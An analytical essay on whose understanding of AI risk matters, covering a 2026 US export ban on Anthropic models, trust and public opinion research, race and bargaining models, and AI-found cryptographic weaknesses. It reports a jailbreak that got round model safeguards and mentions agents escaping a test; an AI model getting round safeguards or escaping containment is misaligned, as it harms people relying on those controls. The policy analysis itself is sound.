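Company heads, their senior staff and a few officials decide whether to train a larger model, release it, or stop a test after an alert. Most other people hear about these choices afterwards, if at all. Reaching the decision-makers is also much cheaper than reaching the public. A project with $10 million could spend $20,000 on each of 500 decision-makers, but only about three cents on each American. A minister's office can start using a new forecasting tool within weeks, without waiting for the public to adopt it.

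The American government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how much can depend on what a few officials know. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky*. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June and gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply.

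The two sides describe the danger very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", but a source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company had never refused a fix and that the first call contained no details. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

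Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the technical facts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. These are the company's own tests, but outside researchers who examined Amazon's report also concluded that the jailbreak did not produce working attack code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. However, FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, which, if true, would mean the danger was much greater.

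Officials therefore seem to have known that a jailbreak existed but not how much it added to what attackers could already do. They could have found out fairly quickly by trying the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order mentioned such a comparison.

Hardly anyone could check the officials before they acted. The Commerce Department did not consult other agencies through a formal review. Its letter didn't mention cybersecurity. According to Gizmodo, the letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models, so even someone who read it could not have tested the officials' real reasoning.

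Outsiders responded quickly once they knew about the ban. Within two days, a group of security experts had published an open letter against it. Bloomberg published the government's letter a few days later, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that officials had drafted it so badly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Meanwhile, the ban had cut off people defending computer systems in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

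The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. It is hard to tell whether the government lifted the controls mainly because of the filter, the critics or its own second thoughts.

If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, acting within hours would have been right, and a public debate would have come too late. A better-informed official, or an independent tester whom the official could call, would have helped that Friday. A shared scale for judging jailbreaks might also have helped. Anthropic has proposed one with four criteria: how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone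 could find it. AI companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so officials would need enough expertise to challenge it.

### The case for informing the public

Well-informed officials may still serve themselves. The threat of being voted out limits this, but only if voters would recognise a serious failure. Suppose an official gains 10 units by hiding a danger and has a 30% chance of being found out. If the official would lose 50 units when exposed, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain. If most voters wouldn't understand what the official had hidden, the official might lose only 20 units when exposed. The expected loss would then be 6, so the official could expect to benefit from hiding the danger.

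Four months after the June order, outsiders still couldn't judge the rules that replaced it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the administration had not released its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it. In an article for the Center for American Progress, he imagines the government secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election. He accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any such order.

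These safeguards require judges, journalists, legislators' staff and independent researchers who understand AI, and a public that cares when they object. Not every voter needs to understand AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the main task of regulating frontier AI, at least for now, may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. A law requiring companies to publish their test results would help inform both groups.

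### Trust and compliance in the pandemic

Governments also depend on the public to carry out some decisions. Lockdowns and vaccination campaigns work only if millions of people cooperate. In the Lancet study *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) looked for national characteristics associated with low infection rates in 177 countries. They used estimated infections from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusted for factors that governments can't easily change, such as altitude, climate and population density. They tested 28 characteristics separately, with a strict threshold for statistical significance (0.05/28, or about 0.0018) to guard against chance findings.

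Countries where people trusted the government had fewer infections, and so did countries where people trusted one another. Bollyky and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile:

| Kind of trust | Fewer infections worldwide, if trust was the cause | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In the government | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
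| In other people | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

Both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries. Neither was associated with the share of infected people who died, and trust in science had no significant association with either outcome.

The condition in the table's heading matters a great deal, because the study compared whole countries and could not show what caused the differences. Places with little trust between people tend to have more inequality and corruption, so testing each factor separately can attribute their effects to trust. Some of the trust surveys were done as late as 2021, when people may have trusted their government because it had handled the pandemic well. The infection figures are also estimates from a model.

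Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, avoided the problem of timing by using measures of trust from before the pandemic. In a smaller group of mostly rich countries, he also found fewer deaths where people trusted the government and one another, though the link weakened as the pandemic went on. Casey also describes a study of 107 countries in which trust in other people was associated with more deaths, possibly because people who trusted their neighbours took fewer precautions around them. The evidence for trust in government is therefore more consistent, although the Lancet study found a larger effect for trust between people.

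Trust also differs from understanding, because it makes people follow advice whether or not the advice is good. Officials' judgement therefore has larger effects, good or bad, when the public trusts them. Suppose official advice saves 100 lives per million people who follow it if it is right, and costs 100 if it is wrong. If officials are right 90% of the time, raising compliance from 50% to 80% increases expected lives saved from 40 to 64 per million people. If they are right only 40% of the time, the same rise in compliance increases expected lives lost from 10 to 16.

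The comparison with AI is weak for the largest risks, because slowing the development of frontier models requires only a few companies to comply, and a government can inspect them whether or not the public trusts it. Public trust would matter more after an AI-enabled cyberattack or a wave of convincing fakes, when officials might have to ask everyone to change passwords or ignore a false announcement.

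### Who leads whom

The argument that voters constrain leaders assumes that voters have opinions of their own. Political scientists have doubted this since at least 1964, when Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Converse found that only about 2.5% of Americans surveyed in 1956 clearly used ideas such as liberalism and conservatism to judge parties and candidates. Interviewers also asked the same people the same policy questions repeatedly over four years. Their answers on whether to leave housing and electricity to private business changed so much that Converse thought a minority held firm views and the rest answered almost at random.

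Later researchers showed that part of this instability came from the questions. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on one subject and found much more stable opinions. If answers to single questions correlate at *r*, averages of *k* similar questions should correlate at:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the answers to any two questions correlate at *r* = 0.3, the average of ten questions has a reliability of 0.81. People may therefore have fairly steady attitudes to AI, even though any single poll question measures them badly.

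John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how opinions spread from politicians, experts and journalists to everyone else. To be persuaded, people must first receive a message and then accept it. Those who follow politics closely are more likely to receive it, but also more likely to notice when it clashes with their existing loyalties and reject it. People who pay moderate attention are therefore often the easiest to persuade. For example, someone who ignores politics might have a 10% chance of hearing an argument and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do, which gives a 9% chance of changing their mind. For a close follower of politics, the figures might be 90% and 20%, which gives 18%. For someone in between, they might be 50% and 60%, which gives 30%.

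Zaller's account also predicts that attentive citizens will divide when their leaders do. While American leaders largely agreed on the Vietnam War, the most attentive citizens supported it most. After the leaders split, attentive liberals and conservatives moved apart in their views of the war. The same could happen with AI if one party's leaders supported restraint and the other's opposed it.

When a voter and a candidate agree on a policy, the voter may have chosen the candidate for that reason or may have picked up the policy from a candidate they already liked. Gabriel Lenz tested these explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) using surveys that interviewed the same voters more than once. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Lenz found that voters who learned the candidates'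 positions mostly adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred, and seldom switched candidates over it. He found similar patterns in other elections. However, voters did judge politicians on performance, especially the state of the economy.

Voters may punish a government for an AI accident they can see, but they are less likely to credit it for preventing a disaster, as with the Y2K repairs.

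But arguments can persuade voters even when their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave Americans arguments on 24 policy issues and told some of them that their own party's leader took the opposite side. The arguments persuaded people about as well with that information as without it. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately afterwards, and participants had to look at arguments that many people would never come across in ordinary life.

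Even firm public opinions may have little effect on the law. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002. They compared what the government did within four years with the preferences of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. When they considered all three together, the preferences of affluent people and interest groups helped predict policy, while those of middle-income people had almost no independent effect.

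Critics don't think this shows that the public is powerless. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals Gilens and Page studied. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got what they wanted 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that Gilens and Page's model explained little of the variation in outcomes, and that its method could understate the influence of ordinary citizens. The rich in these studies are also people at the 90th percentile of income, who are comfortable professionals rather than heads of AI companies.

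A less disputed finding, which may matter more for AI, is that the US government adopted changes only around 43% of the time even when about 80% of the public favoured them. American politics makes new laws hard to pass, so wide public support for restricting AI would not ensure that restrictions become law.

### What the public thinks about AI

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in October also found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the fuller account of Pew's survey, shows that views lean negative even among younger adults, although more people now use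 chatbots.

Views on AI differ little by party so far. A YouGov (2026) poll in early June found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. If Zaller is right, this agreement may last only until party leaders take opposite sides.

Americans have become more concerned about AI, but there is little sign that they know more about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that their views of AI have soured while their use of it has increased. In Quinnipiac's polls, 45% said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025. These self-ratings are a poor test of knowledge, partly because people may feel less knowledgeable after learning how complicated a subject is.

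Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, and they also expect it to bring more change. In Pew surveys from 2024, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than the public did. The experts Pew surveyed had chosen to work on AI, and many benefit from its success, which may make them too optimistic. The two groups had similar views on regulation, with just under 60% of each worrying more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

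People who want AI to slow down may be thinking of jobs rather than extinction. Seven in ten Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Politicians can therefore take polls about the pace of AI as permission to act, but they can't learn from them what law voters would accept as adequate.

Many of the same people doubt that the government or companies will handle AI well. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. That distrust could lead voters to demand independent inspectors or to give up on regulation.

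### When small groups are wrong together

Informing only an elite is risky because its members tend to read the same things, know the same people and share the same interests. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which had enough data and skilled staff but for more than a decade kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or decline. Solar grew by about 25% a year, enough to multiply ninefold in ten years.

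Experts also misjudged which countries were ready for a pandemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second. The Lancet study found no association between countries' scores on this or similar indices and their infection or fatality rates. Bollyky and colleagues add that the indices were meant to identify gaps, not to predict results, so part of the mistake was how people used them.

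The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known explanation for such failures in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). In 1961 President Kennedy's advisers approved an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within three days. Janis argued that the wish to stay united had kept them from voicing doubts. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers, later regretted having been so silent in the meetings. But Roderick Kramer (1998), who had records that Janis lacked, argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained the decision better. If he is right, more open debate among the advisers might not have prevented the invasion.

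Asking the public wouldn't correct most errors of this kind. Educated members of the public did far worse than experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the jury theorem implies that when a large group is poorly informed, its majority can be almost certain to be wrong. Outside experts with different employers and assumptions are a better check, as the security researchers were in June. They are few enough to inform easily, and their livelihoods don't depend on the people they criticise.

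An elite may also understand the danger and mislead everyone else, as Exxon did about climate change. Forethought considers a future in which powerful people keep very good epistemics for themselves and leave everyone else with a distorted picture indefinitely. It also considers the possibility that powerful people's AI systems learn from the same distorted information and leave them confused too. It is unsure which outcome is more likely or which is worse. Improving only the elite's understanding would not prevent the first outcome and might help bring it about.

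Zaller thought the public could rely on experts fairly safely if experts with different political outlooks competed openly. People would have good reason to follow the experts when they all agreed despite their differences, and could follow those who shared their values when the experts split. This works less well for AI as long as many of the best-informed experts work for a few companies and can't discuss what they know.

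### Which decisions need whose understanding

If a company's engineers notice that a model is speeding up its own development much faster than expected, or that agents have escaped from a test, the company may have hours to decide whether to stop. Only its leaders and the staff watching the system can make that decision well, and OpenAI's trouble in the summer shows that the staff's warning has to reach the leaders. Voters can help only in advance, for example by supporting laws that protect employees who report dangers or that require companies to set rules for stopping a test.

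A national law takes months or years to pass, so more people have time to influence it. Public concern can put AI on the agenda, as it did in the 2026 midterms. The details depend on legislators and perhaps a few hundred staff, officials and outside advisers, who have to notice gaps such as a missing rule for models used only inside a company. Most voters will never read the bill, but they can reject a weak one if groups they trust explain what is missing. Teaching those groups is therefore probably a better use of money than teaching everyone.

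A treaty requires leaders in several countries to understand the problem at the same time and to have experts who can judge whether inspections would work. In the United States, a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. When leaders of both parties accept the evidence, the public may not need to understand much of it.

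Agreements without such support are fragile. President Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew three years later. If each change of government brings a 30% chance of withdrawal, an AI agreement has about a 34% chance of surviving three changes. If the chance of withdrawal is 5% each time, the agreement's chance of survival rises to about 86%. Public support could help prevent withdrawal by making it politically damaging, though an opposition party's leaders could probably do more by endorsing the deal from the start.

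An AI treaty would also need China, where voters can't remove the national leadership. Chinese leaders pay attention to public anger, but foreigners who want them to take the danger seriously will get further by talking to Chinese scientists and officials than by trying to persuade 1.4 billion people.

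## How better collective reasoning could make things worse

Knowing more can leave people worse off even when everything they learn is true. Two AI developers may cut corners on safety after learning that they are nearly tied, and a country that learns it would win a war may withdraw its peace offer. Even if everyone learns the same things at the same time, bargains can collapse, official warnings can set off panics, researchers can agree too early, and dangerous AI can arrive sooner. Seizures of power become easier when a few people know much more than everyone else. Races and dangerous discoveries can do harm in either case.

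### Racing against a rival whose progress is visible

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

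Armstrong and his colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose if each responded as well as it could to the others. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
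| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing about either team's capabilities thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would improve that chance, but by no more than it would raise the risk of disaster, so neither team does it. Once teams know their own capabilities, a weak team knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks, so if both teams are weak, the winner will have taken risks.

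When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. With *e* at 1, the leader can set its safety level, *s*, no higher than its lead, because otherwise its rival could overtake it. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore sets *s* at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

More information can also lower the risk in this model. In the fourth row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, letting them see each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. With five hostile teams, information makes little difference because the race is already very dangerous.

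The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a team whose score is higher than its rival's by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mk*))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 95% if *m* is 6. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning, and a close rival is less of a reason to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in this case, because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less. In the example they plot, with two very hostile states, public knowledge becomes the more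 dangerous of the two when *m* is above about 6.

Historical cases illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would probably have slowed that race. But information sped up the race to launch satellites. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but after the launch of Sputnik showed him how far the Soviets had got, the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no race with its neighbours.

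These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, were too poor to build nuclear weapons whatever they knew.

It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a lead becomes more decisive as people become surer how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily to get it. AI developers who believe that more computing power will reliably produce better models may be in a position like that of the Americans in 1942. If so, publishing exactly how far each developer has got could be risky.

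Both models assume that every team already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, which is the knowledge that matters most to Finnveden's argument. They therefore show that teams may become more reckless when they learn about *each other*, but not what happens when teams learn that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. Learning that a disaster would be much worse than a rival's victory would reduce *e*, which always lowers the risk in Armstrong's model. With two teams, public capabilities and *µ* at 1, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to 42%.

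The teams in these models also cannot make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a race in which the leader offers to share other discoveries if the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, but when the prize for winning is large, it holds only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. The two sides need to know roughly how large the gap is to tell whether a deal is possible, so hiding their capabilities could also make them miss a chance to stop racing.

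### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that information can destroy a bargain. For example, two farmers who know that hail will ruin one of their crops, but not whose, might plan to share whatever survives. If a forecaster announces which field the hail will hit before they sign an agreement, the farmer whose crop is safe will refuse to share. The forecast doesn't save any grain, and both farmers would have voted beforehand not to hear it.

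The same can happen in a conflict. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from a fight, so both prefer a 50–50 split. If they learn that A would certainly win, A expects 80 from a fight and rejects the even split.

They could still avoid the fight. B now expects nothing from it, so both would prefer a split of 85–15. The new information would then move 35 units from B to A without destroying any. But this requires B to trust A to hand over the 15. If B can't, perhaps because A will soon be strong enough to take everything back, they may fight after all and lose the 20.

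Less conclusive forecasts do less damage. If A's chance of winning is *q*, A expects 80*q* from a fight, so it will accept an even split as long as *q* is no more than 62.5%. A forecast that gives A a 60% chance of winning therefore would not stop the two sides from splitting evenly.

Information can also save a bargain. If A and B each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from a fight, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. A forecast they both trusted would show at least one of them that its estimate was too high. Fearon's work on private information suggests that this happens in real wars. Nobody knows whether accurate forecasts would save more bargains than they ruined, but the parties can avoid the problem Hirshleifer found by making their agreement before the news arrives.

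Better forecasting could make it harder to agree on how to share the benefits of superintelligence. Several developers and countries can still imagine losing the race, so each has a selfish reason to promise the losers a decent share. That reason will weaken if forecasters learn to identify the winner a year in advance. This is an argument for agreeing on terms early, though an early promise would still need some means of enforcement against a winner that no longer wanted to keep it.

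### Dangerous discoveries and the encryption findings of 2026

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a pathogen. In 2026, AI companies faced an unusually serious one.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and publishing them let other cryptographers check the work and avoid a flawed design.

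Other discoveries were too dangerous to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have them.

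*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing the matter privately with the government since the summer. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

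The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied. The NSA has also proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If the government demands clearances, they would be its strictest limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried, and ultimately failed, to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

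Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, accepts the secrecy but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust modern ciphers because experts have spent decades trying to break them in public. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the field's reputation, but not obviously in opposing a slowdown.

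Her case depends largely on how soon others would make the same discovery. Suppose the world will replace a weak cipher in five years without a warning, or in 18 months with one. If researchers find the weakness now, there is a 20% chance that a hostile state steals the result after three months. The cipher would then be exposed for 15 months, so the research leads to three months of exposure on average. Without the research:

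- a hostile state that finds the weakness by itself in two years can exploit it secretly for three years;
- one that would need ten years finds it too late to use.

The research prevents almost three years of exposure in the first case but adds three months in the second. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for the first case because it suggests that anyone with a similar model could do so too.

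Once defenders have been warned, the benefits and risks of further research change. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA on 2 December urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to start replacing old encryption faster immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to switch in several years, now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Turning a known weakness into a working attack would now give defenders little extra warning but would be very useful to a thief. Trying to break the new standards is much more valuable, since everyone is about to depend on them. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly said there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing replacements for the old ones.

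Goldwasser's argument is therefore strong for research on the new ciphers and fairly weak for further work on the old ones. A general pause would stop both kinds of research. On a podcast, Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted that the government should decide how companies do this research and who sees the results, but called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

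The encryption findings would do harm if they spread widely, because attackers would learn of them before everyone had replaced the old ciphers. But if only a few people know of them, independent cryptographers can't examine the secret attacks and judge how practical they are, which they could do for the attacks Anthropic published.

### When everyone watches the same signal

The government also had to warn people about the weaknesses without saying what they were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that resulted. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, but independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades because of separate, undisclosed discoveries about encryption already in use. The same day, it and two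 other government bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Someone who followed only the headlines could have concluded that both the old encryption and its replacement were broken.

Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday an official was telling reporters that nobody needed to hoard food.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin explained how a public announcement can do harm in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each person wants to match both the truth and what others do, as a trader must when the price depends on other traders. Everyone has some private information and also sees one public announcement. Because the announcement helps them predict what others will do, they give it more weight than its accuracy deserves, so an error in it misleads all of them at once.

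Let *α* be the precision of the announcement (one divided by the variance of its error), *β* the precision of each person's private information, and *r* the importance of matching other people, from 0 to 1. The weight that people give the announcement is:

*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))

When *r* is 0, people give the announcement the weight that makes their estimates as accurate as possible. If *r* is 0.75 and the announcement is only a tenth as precise as private information, they give it a weight of 29%, though the most accurate weight would be 9%. Their average squared error is then 33% higher than it would have been without any announcement.

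The economist Lars Svensson (2006) argued in a comment on the article that this rarely happens even in the model. Making an announcement slightly more precise can do harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information. If it is at least as precise as that information, people are always better off with it. In the example, an equally precise announcement would reduce the error to 68% of its original size. Svensson pointed out that central banks, the subject of the original debate, usually know at least as much about the economy as any one trader does.

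The same is probably true of government warnings about AI, because most people have little private information about unreleased models. Morris and Shin also assume that acting alike has no value to society. That may suit a model of traders, where one person's gain from correctly guessing what others will do is another's loss, but people who need to replace a cipher or agree on a treaty gain a great deal from acting together.

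It isn't clear that investors overreacted in December. A currency that relies on cryptography should lose some value when officials announce that some cryptography is weaker than people thought. The warning also prompted Google and the software group Mozilla to speed up their upgrades, according to The Jerusalem Post. Much of the confusion probably came from vague and apparently contradictory messages. The joint statement on Saturday cleared up some of it by explaining that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the attack published on Monday and did not affect the new standards. The government and the companies could have said both on Wednesday without helping an attacker much.

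### Agreeing too soon

Researchers who share everything may all abandon a good idea after the same unlucky result. Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between a familiar method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better. In each round, they use whichever method they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Anyone who gives up on the new method stops producing evidence about it, so if they all give up, they never discover their mistake.

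Zollman found that groups in which each scientist heard from only two others settled on the better method more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else.

Suppose five laboratories each test a new method that is better than the old one, and each has a 30% chance of getting a result that makes the new method look worse. If they pool their data, the larger sample reduces the chance of a misleading result to about 12%, but all five drop the method when it happens. If they work separately, the chance that all five get misleading results and drop the method is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Otherwise, at least one laboratory keeps testing and can later persuade the rest.

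In a later article, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a researcher looked for bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients and found none, partly because he used an unsuitable stain. Most scientists then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

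In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far Zollman's result extends, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They varied the number of scientists, the amount of data each collected and the difference between the two methods. Less communication helped only in the narrow range of cases where the problem was hard because there were few scientists, little data and hardly any difference between the methods. In other cases, well-connected groups did about as well as less connected ones and reached the answer sooner.

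The same pattern holds for the laboratories. If each has only a 5% chance of a misleading result, pooling their data reduces that chance to about 0.01%, so working separately has almost no benefit. Even in the harder case, working separately is worse at first. After one round, an average of 70% of separate laboratories would favour the better method, compared with 88% of those that pooled their data.

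Research on AI risk may well fall in the narrow range, since there are few researchers and little direct evidence about a takeover. But the problem is urgent, and a network that finds the truth more reliably after ten years doesn't help a government that has to decide in one. Keeping people apart is also a clumsy way to keep an unpopular idea under study. A funder can instead pay two or three groups to continue testing it while everyone shares results, which preserves most of the benefit of communication. This would not correct an error that all the groups share, such as one they picked up from the same AI system.

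### Foresight in a few hands

A ruler who wants to break the law needs other people's help, which is easier to get if the ruler knows who would refuse. Suppose an illegal order requires ten officials, any one of whom can stop it by refusing. If each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, the order succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose an AI tool identifies 80% of those who would refuse, and the ruler replaces them with loyalists beforehand. Each official's chance of refusing falls to 6%, and the order succeeds with probability 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how moderately accurate predictions could remove a safeguard that depends on rulers not knowing who will resist.

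80,000 Hours accepts that better forecasting or negotiation tools could help one group gain an illegitimate advantage over others and, in extreme cases, seize power. It still expects the tools to prevent more harm than they enable, because it thinks malicious people are rare. This does little to address the danger of a power seizure, since one malicious ruler with good tools may be enough. Its better reply is that developers should deliberately give the tools to the public and to important institutions, because by default the most powerful people will get the best ones. In the example, officials with a similar tool might notice that the ruler was replacing people who would refuse, and might learn that many of their colleagues would refuse with them. However, the ruler would still know more about the officials than they knew about the ruler, and could dismiss them.

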